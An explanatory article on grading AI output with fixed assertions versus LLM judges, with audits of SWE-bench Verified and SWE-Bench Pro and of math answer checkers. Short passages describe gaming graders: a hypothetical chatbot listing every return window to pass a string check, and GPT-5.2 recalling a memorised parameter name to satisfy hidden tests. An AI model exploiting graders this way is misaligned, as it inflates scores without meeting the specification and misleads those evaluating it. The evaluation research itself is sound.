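# Fixed test assertions and LLM judges: how each copes with changing specifications and with reworded answers

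## Two ways to grade an AI system's output

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. Many products also let the model take actions, such as editing files, running code or changing database records. Developers call such a system an agent. To find out how well a model or agent works, developers run it on a set of tasks and grade each result. A shared set of tasks with its own grading method is a benchmark. People can grade the results, but they are slow and expensive, and a team may want to rerun several hundred tasks after every change to its system. Developers therefore automate much of the grading, and they have two main ways to do it.

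A fixed assertion is a check in code that always gives the same verdict on the same output. It might search the output for a phrase, run a test or query a database. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the output and decides whether it meets a criterion written in plain language, such as "the reply is polite". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the terms "code-based" and "model-based" graders for these. A grader is whatever issues the verdict, whether an assertion, a judge or a person. A grader is called a verifier if developers use its verdicts as the reward in training, so that the system learns to produce more of what passes.

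A verdict is wrong when it disagrees with the specification, which here means what a system's owners intend it to do, whether or not they have written it all down. *PolicyBank* (2026), a study of agents that work under company policies, also separates the written policy from the requirement behind it, because the written policy can have gaps. A false acceptance passes an output that does not meet the specification, and a false rejection fails an output that does.

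For example, a shop that accepts returns within 30 days might have a chatbot that answers customers who ask how long they have. An assertion could grade the reply by searching it for "30 days". An LLM judge could instead grade it against the criterion "states the return window correctly", using a copy of the shop's policy.

### How an assertion reaches its verdict

An assertion typically extracts the part of the output that matters, normalises it (removes differences of form that should not count) and compares the result with an expected value. The shop's assertion extracts the whole reply. It might normalise the reply by converting it to lower case and collapsing double spaces. It then checks whether the result contains the string "30 days".

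Mathematics needs more care at each step because a correct answer can take many forms. The procedure in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) extracts the model's last boxed expression or, if there is none, whatever follows "the final answer is". It does not fall back on the last number in the text, because a number from the working could match the right answer by coincidence. Normalisation strips units and currency signs and puts fractions and roots into a standard form. If both answers are numbers, the comparison allows a difference of one millionth. As a last resort, software subtracts one expression from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero.

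An experiment by Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows how much the extraction step alone can affect a score. Verma generated one set of answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored those same answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases like "answer is", often picked up intermediate arithmetic and gave 54.59%.

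The simplest kind of assertion compares strings. The machine-learning writer Raschka recommends exact match where the answer has one canonical form, such as the label "positive" or "negative". For structured data in JSON, Raschka would parse the output and compare the required fields, so that field order doesn't matter. For generated code, the natural check is a unit test, a small program that runs the code on known inputs and checks for the expected results.

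When testing an agent, an assertion can ignore most of the text and check what the agent did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, works this way. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle, exchange two other items, and hear how much money each option would save. The agent can conduct the conversation in any way, and it passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome, in which the bottle's return is the only change, and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may not be sufficient for success, because an agent that issued the return without the customer's explicit confirmation would break the shop's policy and still pass.

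### How a judge reaches its verdict

An LLM judge receives a prompt with instructions, the output, a criterion and sometimes a reference answer. It generates a reply, and a few lines of code extract the verdict. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) is typical for questions with a known answer. It contains the question, the reference, the candidate answer and an instruction to accept the candidate only if its final answer means the same as the reference. The judge may write its reasoning first but must end with "Final answer: True" or "Final answer: False".

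LLM judges differ in how much material they receive and how much they decide at once. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, gives the judge one criterion at a time. Its prompt was written in four versions, with and without an expert's reference answer, and with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The version in use includes the reference answer and asks for "true" or "false" without written reasoning. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on agent security, gives the judge a whole conversation and a list of expected outcomes. The judge returns a short rationale and a yes or no for each outcome, and the agent earns the point only if every answer is yes. A list of criteria that a judge applies one by one is called a rubric, and the criteria often carry different weights.

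An LLM judge is useful for grading output when nobody can list the acceptable strings. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday requests, uses a judge for 90 of its 100 tasks because their output is free-form, such as a note, a reply or an edited file. Each criterion is one short statement that is either true or false, to keep the judge's work simple.

But a judge can only assess what is in its prompt. *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark of data-engineering work, tried two judge models in place of its grading scripts, with each case's scoring rules in the prompt. It kept the scripts, which run the agent's output against a live database and check the results row by row. A judge that only reads the code doesn't have those results. The shop has the same problem if its chatbot writes "I have refunded you", because a judge given only the conversation cannot check whether the refund was made.

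### Three answers to one question

Suppose the chatbot gives three different answers about the 30-day policy. The judge's column shows the verdicts of a judge that works as intended.

| Answer | Correct? | Assertion: contains "30 days" | Judge: "states the return window correctly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | yes | pass | pass |
| "thirty days" | yes | fail (false rejection) | pass |
| "60 days, not 30 days as before" | no | pass (false acceptance) | fail |

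The shop can patch the assertion to convert number words to digits during normalisation and to reject any reply that mentions a second number of days. But each patch covers only a form that somebody has thought of, and it may break another. For example, the correct reply "30 days, and refunds take 5 days" would now fail.

The judge needs the policy in its prompt, because without it the word "correctly" has no definite meaning. If the shop leaves the policy out, the judge must rely on what it learned in training about how shops usually handle returns. An answer such as "a month" also requires the judge to decide a question that the criterion does not address.

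Both kinds of grader make such mistakes in practice. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 graded tasks from four benchmarks of tool-using agents, two that rely mainly on assertions and two that use judges. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%). In one false acceptance, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without making the return. The agent passed because the check did not require the database to change.

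One of the false rejections was caused by a wrong expected value, not by wording. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the assertion required the string "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. A more flexible comparison would not have helped, and a judge with $1,628 as its reference answer should have failed the agent too.

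### The policy changes to 45 days

An expected value can also become outdated. Suppose the shop extends its return window to 45 days. An assertion that searches for "30 days" now passes the old answer and fails the correct one. Whether a judge handles the change depends on its criterion. If the shop had written "states that the return window is 30 days", the judge would make the same mistake.

| Grader, after the change | "30 days" | "45 days" | "forty-five days" |
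|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion that searches for "30 days" | pass | fail | fail |
| Judge: "states that the return window is 30 days" | pass | fail | fail |
| Assertion that looks up the number in the current policy | fail | pass | fail |
| Judge: "states the return window correctly", with the current policy | fail | pass | pass |

Either kind of grader can follow the change if it reads the number from the current policy, and either goes out of date if somebody has copied the old number into it. A judge with last year's policy document in its prompt is also out of date. The choice between code and model matters for the last column, where only the wording varies.

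Specification drift is a growing gap between what the grader checks and what the specification now requires. The shop's policy change opens the gap in a day. The gap can also open slowly through criteria drift, in which people's standards change as they look at outputs. For example, after reading a hundred replies, the shop's manager may decide that a good answer also has to mention the receipt.

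*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) shows what keeping assertions current involves. The benchmark has 668 customer-support tickets, and in its two main settings the company's policies change over six stages. For example, responsibility for leaked access keys moves to the security team. Code grades each ticket by comparing the final state of the ticketing system with an expected state. After each policy change, the designers solve all the carried-over tickets again under the revised rules to update the expected states. They also confirm that a scripted agent that follows the rules passes every ticket, and that the grader rejects deliberately altered outcomes. This works because each rule is a formal record that names the fields it governs. A shop whose policy is a paragraph on a website would have to build that record first, whereas an LLM judge can use the paragraph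 as it is.

Putting the current policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the judge applies it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four question sets and tested whether 13 judge models graded by the new ones. On science questions with a randomly substituted answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop was steepest where the candidate answer matched the new reference, because judges often rejected answers that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The newer GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is much smaller in at least some later models. The problem was also worse for widely known subjects. A judge probably learned little about one shop's return window in training, so the risk is greater when the change concerns something like a tax rate or the holder of a public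 office.

### What the errors do to a score

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of incorrect outputs that it passes. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct outputs that it fails. If the true pass rate is *t*, the grader passes a share 1 − *r* of the correct outputs and a share *a* of the incorrect ones, so it reports (1 − *r*)*t* + *a*(1 − *t*). Rearranged, this is:

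reported pass rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*) × true pass rate

Take a chatbot that answers 60% of questions correctly, and two graders with invented error rates. The numbers are illustrative.

| | *a* | *r* | 1 − *a* − *r* | Reported rate (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 1% | 14% | 0.85 | 52% |
| Judge | 10% | 5% | 0.85 | 61% |

Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct. The assertion fails 84 of those and passes 4 of the 400 incorrect ones, for a total of 520 passes. The judge fails 30 correct answers and passes 40 incorrect ones, for a total of 610. The judge's total is close to the true 600 only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. It gets 70 of the 1,000 verdicts wrong, compared with 88 for the assertion.

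The factor 1 − *a* − *r*, which statisticians call Youden's J from work on medical tests, measures how well a grader separates good outputs from bad. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by it, because the difference a grader measures between two systems is the true difference multiplied by this factor. If the chatbot improves from 60% to 70%, both graders' scores rise by 8.5 points. A perfect grader has a value of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a value of 0. A stale grader can have a negative value. If the chatbot only answers "30 days" or "45 days", after the policy change the old assertion passes every wrong answer and fails every right one. Both error rates are 100%, the factor is −1, and the score falls as the chatbot improves.

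Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that an imperfect judge overstates a system's true rate of correct outputs when that rate is low and understates it when it is high. The crossover is at *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is about 67% for the judge in the table and 7% for the assertion. The judge in the table would give a chatbot that is right 90% of the time a score of 86.5%. To correct the score, people can label a sample of outputs, estimate *a* and *r* from it, and solve the formula for the true rate. For the assertion, (52% − 1%)/0.85 gives back 60%. The sample has to be fairly large. In one of their examples, a judge with *a* = 30% and *r* = 10% needs about 200 labelled outputs before the uncertainty interval is narrower than ten points.

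For a real grader, these rates have to be estimated. When *ShellBench*'s judge was checked against human annotators, it passed 12 of the 76 criteria that they had failed and failed 16 of the 202 that they had passed. These counts put *a* at about 16% and *r* at about 8%, although the designers stratified the sample by the judge's verdicts, so the rates over the whole benchmark may differ. The table's pattern, in which assertions err by rejecting and judges by accepting, may not hold for a given grader. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers and found both tendencies, but also enough exceptions that they attribute the direction of error to what a grader checks and who built it.

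The formula also treats *a* and *r* as fixed properties of the grader, but they may differ from one system to the next. Suppose a second chatbot is right 65% of the time but often writes "thirty days", so the assertion rejects 25% of its correct answers instead of 14%. It scores 49%, below the 52% of the first chatbot, which is actually worse. Correcting its score with the first chatbot's error rates gives 57%, still below the first chatbot's true accuracy of 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data. On one set of biology questions, a single judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's, which is barely better than chance. Error rates from a labelled sample of one system's outputs are therefore a poor basis for comparing it with another system until someone has checked that they apply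 to both.

### What can move and what can be reworded

When a score changes, the system may have improved or got worse. Three other things may have moved instead.

The right answer can change because either the requirement or the facts change. The requirement changes when the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 45. But even under the same policy, the right answer to whether a customer's order is still returnable can be yes one day and no a week later. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, met this problem when they altered the databases behind an existing set of agent tasks. Because this made the stored answers out of date, Ren and Zhang recomputed the correct ones for all 3,608 versions of the databases.

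The grader can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a judge that runs as an online service, where a model update can change its scoring without notice. Judge drift is a change in verdicts caused by a change in the judge model while the outputs and criteria stay the same. An assertion's code can also change, but only if somebody edits it, and the old version can still be run for comparison.

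Rewording changes the form of an output or a criterion but not its meaning or correctness. An output might change from "30 days" to "thirty days", and a criterion from "states the return window correctly" to "gives the customer the right deadline for returns". An ideal judge would give the same verdicts under both versions of the criterion. In some benchmarks, the criteria vary unintentionally. In LiveMCPBench, one of the four benchmarks that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, a model writes new criteria for every task on each run, and these can differ in strictness as well as wording. Over 23 runs of the same setup, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, though part of that spread comes from the agent also behaving differently from run to run.

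A grader that changes its grade when an answer is reworded makes accidental errors, and a system can also game it by raising its grade without better meeting the specification. A chatbot that told every customer "you have 14 days, 30 days, 45 days or 60 days, depending on the item" would pass the shop's original assertion, and would still pass if the shop updated the number.

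## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: tests that demand something other than the written task

The shop wrote its assertion to fit its own policy. The assertions in SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, instead come from existing software projects, whose developers wrote them for a different purpose. Many of the wrong verdicts on these benchmarks result from reusing those assertions.

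### How the benchmarks grade a code change

Open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub keep public lists of reported problems, called issues. A developer who fixes an issue submits a pull request, which contains the code change and usually new or edited tests. The original SWE-bench (2023) pairs issues from 12 Python projects with the pull requests that fixed them. A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch.

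Two sets of tests then grade the patch, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The tests in one set fail on the unfixed code and pass once the project's own fix is applied, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The others are regression tests, which pass before and after the fix and check that the patch broke nothing else. The model sees neither set. It solves the task only if every test passes, so one unfair test is enough to fail a correct patch.

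OpenAI knew in 2024 that some of the tests were unfair. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has longer tasks. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) says that each task adds written requirements and a description of any new interfaces to the problem statement, which gives the model more information about what the tests check.

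### Tests written for one particular fix

Developers add tests to a pull request to confirm that their new code works. Because they know that code, their tests can call its functions by name and check for its exact output. This causes no trouble inside the project, because nobody has to write the fix again. But a benchmark runs the same tests on patches from models that have never seen the fix, and a correct patch can fail because it names a function differently or produces different output.

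The tests for the task pylint-4551 depend on a function name that the issue never mentions. Pylint checks Python code, and one of its components draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code such as `a: str`, and asked for output like "a : String". The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. If a model's patch has no function with that exact name, Python raises an import error before running any test in the file, and the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

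In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the task describes. Sympy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The task's text comes from an issue about the function omitting the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. But the original pull request fixed that issue and two others, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests check all of these changes. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

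Tests like pylint's, which OpenAI calls narrow, reject correct solutions because they accept only one way of doing what the issue asks. Tests like sympy's, which OpenAI calls wide, do so because they check behaviour that the issue does not mention.

A test can be narrow without requiring a specific function name. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes django-16667, in which a date field in the web framework Django crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year. To resolve the issue as written, a patch only has to stop the crash, but the test requires the code to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. This is the same kind of mistake as the shop's rejection of "thirty days", but no normalisation rule would help here, because the two outputs really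 are different and both resolve the issue.

An LLM judge that read only the issue and the patch would have no reason to require "0-0-0" or `get_annotation`, but it would not see the patch run.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. If any engineer reported a fault, another team checked it.

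Reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Tests were too narrow in 49 problems (35.5%) and too wide in 26 (18.8%), and the remaining 7 (5.1%) had other faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which were ones a strong model often failed. Tests that reject correct patches cause such failures, so faulty problems were bound to be over-represented. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or about 16%. The true share is probably higher, because even if o3 solved a problem reliably, which rules out an impossible test, the test could still be narrow, with requirements that models usually happen to meet.

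Other reviews of Verified give figures on either side of 16%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give the lowest, estimating an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole set. They inspected 40 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read all 500 problems together with the original discussions and found that the pull request and the issue did not match in 68 (13.6%). In 12 of those, as in sympy-18199, the change resolves several issues but the task describes only one. The mismatches were concentrated in the kind of problem OpenAI had reviewed, affecting 41.2% of the 34 problems that no system on the leaderboard had solved but only 5.7% of those that more than 100 systems had solved.

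Aggarwal and Hu give the highest estimate, 23%, and use the strictest definition. They count a problem as faulty if at least one reasonable correct fix would fail its tests, even if people would rarely write that fix. Wang and colleagues instead compare the pull request with the issue. In nearly half of their 68 cases, the project's own fix was incomplete or introduced new bugs.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

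When OpenAI dropped Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on Pro's public set was then partway through an eight-month rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that set too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks in the public set, and flagged 286 that looked faulty. Two parallel reviews then examined those 286. In one, AI agents explored each project's code, ran its tests and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter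 didn't flag, so both counts exclude any faults it missed.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests, its new name for narrow ones, enforce details of implementation that the task does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts, its new name for the cause of wide tests, leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches pass.
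- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder, in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions contradict its hidden test. The instructions call for a single space, but the test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

The agents and the engineers agreed more on whether a task was broken than on what was wrong with it. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the fault types the agents assigned in 74% of cases, a figure sometimes misread as the rate of agreement on which tasks are broken. The two groups differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation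 of Pro five months after making it.

An independent auditor had warned against Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it, based on 100 randomly chosen tasks. The method resembled that of Jonathan Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 rated how well each task's tests covered the requirements, from 1 to 5, and Gabor checked the low-rated tasks by hand. The audit mainly found that Pro's tests were too lenient, whereas OpenAI emphasized tests that were too strict. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, for example, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. A few tests were wrong. One from the project flipt requires the code to answer "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain it, because the original developers had made that mistake and corrected it only later.

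Part of the disagreement may come from how each audit looked for faults. OpenAI's filter used traces of failed attempts, and a test that lets an incomplete patch through leaves no failure to investigate. Narrow and wide tests lower a score and low-coverage tests raise it, so the balance between them affects how to read the score. Scale AI's own later review is closer to OpenAI's view. Dan and colleagues list 141 tasks whose main fault was an unstated requirement and 34 whose main fault was insufficient tests. These counts don't cover whether a passing patch is good enough to use, which is a stricter standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of passing patches.

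| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Faulty | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Verified | 40 that five leading systems failed | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Verified | all 500 | 68 | 14% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | all 500 | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agents | Pro | 286 from a filter | 200 | 27% |
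| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | Pro | 286 from a filter | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | all 731 | 258 | 35% |

### How memorised fixes get past a mismatched test

Both benchmarks draw on public projects whose fixes are also public, so a model may have seen the answer to a task in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. It raises scores on any benchmark, but it is a worse problem when the tests demand details that the task leaves out, because a model that has seen the fix may already know them.

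OpenAI noticed the effect when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In django-14725, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

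Suppose two models are equally good programmers, but only one has read Django's release notes. Both write a working feature. The model that read the notes names the parameter `edit_only` and passes, while the other picks a different sensible name and fails. Memory would also help on a fair test, but a skilled model could pass without it. In the earlier formula, the model with more exposure has a lower false rejection rate, so the benchmark can rank it above a better programmer.

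To see how widespread memorisation was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem in Verified, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django problem, down to the line numbers of the change, when given only the problem's identification number.

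Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much of the score depends on familiarity. They first showed several models each issue piece by piece, without access to the code, and had people check the replies for details that were not in the prompt. Every model recalled something, such as the name of the affected file, on more than 65% of the problems, and parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. They then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, reordering and rewriting code, and renaming things throughout, without changing what the code does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise left the pass rate about the same on issues that were newer than the models, so it does not seem to make tasks harder in itself. However, the drop does not measure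 only memorised fixes, because disguising Django also removes the advantage of knowing Django in general, which helps anybody who works on it.

High scores don't show how models pass these tests. If the 82 faulty problems in Verified had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. *Claude Mythos system card preview* discusses the 93.9% that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored in April 2026. To reach that score, the model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82. Aggarwal and Hu list three ways to meet an unstated requirement: guess it, infer it from the rest of the project's code, or recall it from training. Inferring it is a genuine skill, but a pass looks the same in all three cases.

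SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to be less exposed to memorisation. OpenAI's probes in February found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's April launch announcement for GPT-5.5 had a note about evidence of memorisation beside the model's Pro score.

### Finding and repairing the faults

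Defenders of fixed tests can reply that people found all these faults because they could read the tests. Anyone can read the import line in pylint-4551 and see what is wrong with it. Whoever repairs a test can rerun it on old patches and see exactly which verdicts change. When an LLM judge gives a wrong verdict, there may be no single line that a person can correct.

Using LLMs has also made it much cheaper to find tasks with overly strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu gave two LLM judges from different companies the text of each task and its tests, and flagged the task if both judges thought that a reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks whose tests were already known to be sound or too strict, the pair caught 89% of those that human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The judges assess only the tests, and running code still determines whether a patch passes.

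Repair is harder than detection, because a looser test may also accept wrong patches. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Of these, 61% now passed. As a control, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a case related to the reported problem. Some of the 61% are probably also wrong. One loosened test was meant to accept any correct file path for pylint, but it would also accept a wrong one such as "/tmp/pylint". The looser tests would add 33 to 60 solved problems to each leading system's score, so these figures are upper limits on the real gain.

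Scale AI mostly left the tests alone and corrected the written tasks. One task, from the security scanner vuls, requires the model to list the applications on a Mac. The original instructions were to keep names exactly as the system returned them, and models reported "Sample.app" where the hidden test expected "Sample". After the instructions were changed to require removing the ".app" ending, all five AI systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the task, which none had solved before. Scale AI accepted a rewritten task only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original fix and worked from the new text alone, wrote code that passed the hidden tests.

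If a test depends on how the original fix is written, stating the requirement gives the solution away, so Scale AI discarded such tasks. Long lists of requirements can also include too much, and the independent auditor had already complained that many of Pro's requirements described details of the original fix that no test checks.

In all, Scale AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. More than half of these 480 tasks had faults in the grading software or its environment, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests when only a few counted. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits. The best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. This suggests that almost none of them are now unfair, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, since the public fixes are older than the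 models.

Scale AI released the repaired tasks, so outsiders can check them, but they cannot check OpenAI's audits in the same way. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about Pro without saying which tasks it had labelled as broken, and argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of what its auditors found.

### Faults from the start and faults that came later

Most of these faults are not specification drift. The test for pylint-4551 has required `get_annotation` since SWE-bench came out, and the issue text hasn't changed either, so the mismatch between them was there from the start.

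In some tasks, though, the requirement changed before anyone built the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found 18 problems in Verified in which people had added to the issue or changed it in later discussion. For example, a project's maintainers might agree on a different behaviour from the one the reporter requested, and the developer would then write the fix and its tests to match. The benchmark gives the model the opening message but grades it with tests written after the discussion, so a model that follows the message is working to an outdated requirement.

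Tests can also develop faults over time because they depend on outside software and websites that change. Nine of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, had outside dependencies that changed after its designers built it, according to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes for version 2.1. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on Epoch's computers. Typical causes include tests that need network access and incompatible software versions. Contamination can also grow with each generation of models as fixes and discussions of the benchmark spread online, even when the tasks and tests stay the same.

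Old faults also matter more as models improve. A system that solves 20% of Verified fails 400 problems, and 82 faulty ones make up at most about a fifth of its failures. A system that solves 80.9% fails about 96, and the same 82 could account for most of them.

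## Checking mathematical answers by rule and by model

Mathematics allows a closer comparison of rule-based graders and LLM judges than coding does. A coding benchmark's tests run the patch, whereas a judge can usually only read it. In mathematics, both graders receive a model's final answer and a reference answer and decide whether the two are equal, so researchers can count each grader's errors on the same material.

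### Why rules reject equal answers

A rule-based checker extracts, normalises and compares answers. It fails when it cannot parse the notation or when normalisation removes something that mattered.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of "0.5π" and "90°", which are the same angle in different units. Many checkers strip degree signs so that "18.8°" can match "18.8". Such a checker compares 1.57 (0.5π) with 90 and rejects the answer. If it strips time units too, it rejects "180 minutes" for "3 hours" because it compares 180 with 3. Stripping units can also make a checker accept a wrong answer, such as "3 minutes" for "3 hours".

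Notation causes other failures. One problem in the study is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross inside it. The reference answer uses the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. A model wrote this out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, and the rules rejected it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure to match "−4ni" with "−4in", which differed only in the order of the letters and the typeface of the i.

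Some answers contain words, as in a puzzle that *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes about whether a stopped clock or a slow one is right more often. The reference answer is a full sentence, and the checker rejected the model's answer, "stopped". In another problem, the reference answer is 6.46 days and the model gave 84/13 days, which is about 6.4615. Most people would accept that, but a rule-based checker can do so only if someone has decided how much rounding to allow.

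Developers can add a rule for each case they notice, but they don't always do so. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a checker that accepts several ways of typesetting ½ as a fraction but treats ½ and 0.5 as different answers. Benchmark designers can also avoid the problem by choosing questions with simple answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that this limits which questions a benchmark can include.

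### How many correct answers rules reject

Huang and colleagues measured the errors on 8,000 answers, 2,000 from each of four datasets that developers use to train models in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as matching the reference or not. Two people then labelled a sample of 1,000 answers, a fifth of them from a separate science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

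The study reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answers a grader passes that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that it passes, or 1 − *r* in the earlier notation. In the invented shop example, the assertion passed 520 of the chatbot's answers, of which 516 were correct, so its precision was 99%. There were 600 correct answers in total, so its recall was 86%.

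Real checkers have similar numbers. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, all three checkers in the study had a precision of about 99% or more. Average recall was 86% for the simplest, which mainly matches strings, and 92% to 93% for the two that parse mathematical notation. The study's headline figure of 86% is therefore the recall of the weakest checker. Recall ranged from 78% to 88% on the hardest dataset, and from only 35% to 58% on the science questions, where answers vary more in form.

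Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Math-Verify, a widely used checker from the AI company Hugging Face, recognised about 92% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models and a larger share of the correct answers from two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and which tend to have more complicated answers. A benchmark graded by such rules therefore understates the gap between weak and strong models.

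Xu and colleagues had a smaller DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two LLM judges agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5%) were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found that 199 were correct. The most common reason for rejecting these 87,000 answers was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

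The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers. The model attempted each problem four times, so the 87,000 are less than 9% of all its answers. The 38.5% also depends on how often the model is right, since a model that rarely makes mistakes gives the checker few true errors to reject.

### How much depends on the checker

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests checkers on rewritten reference answers rather than on models' answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction with a different typesetting command. Any rejection of such a rewrite is an error, so nobody has to label the results.

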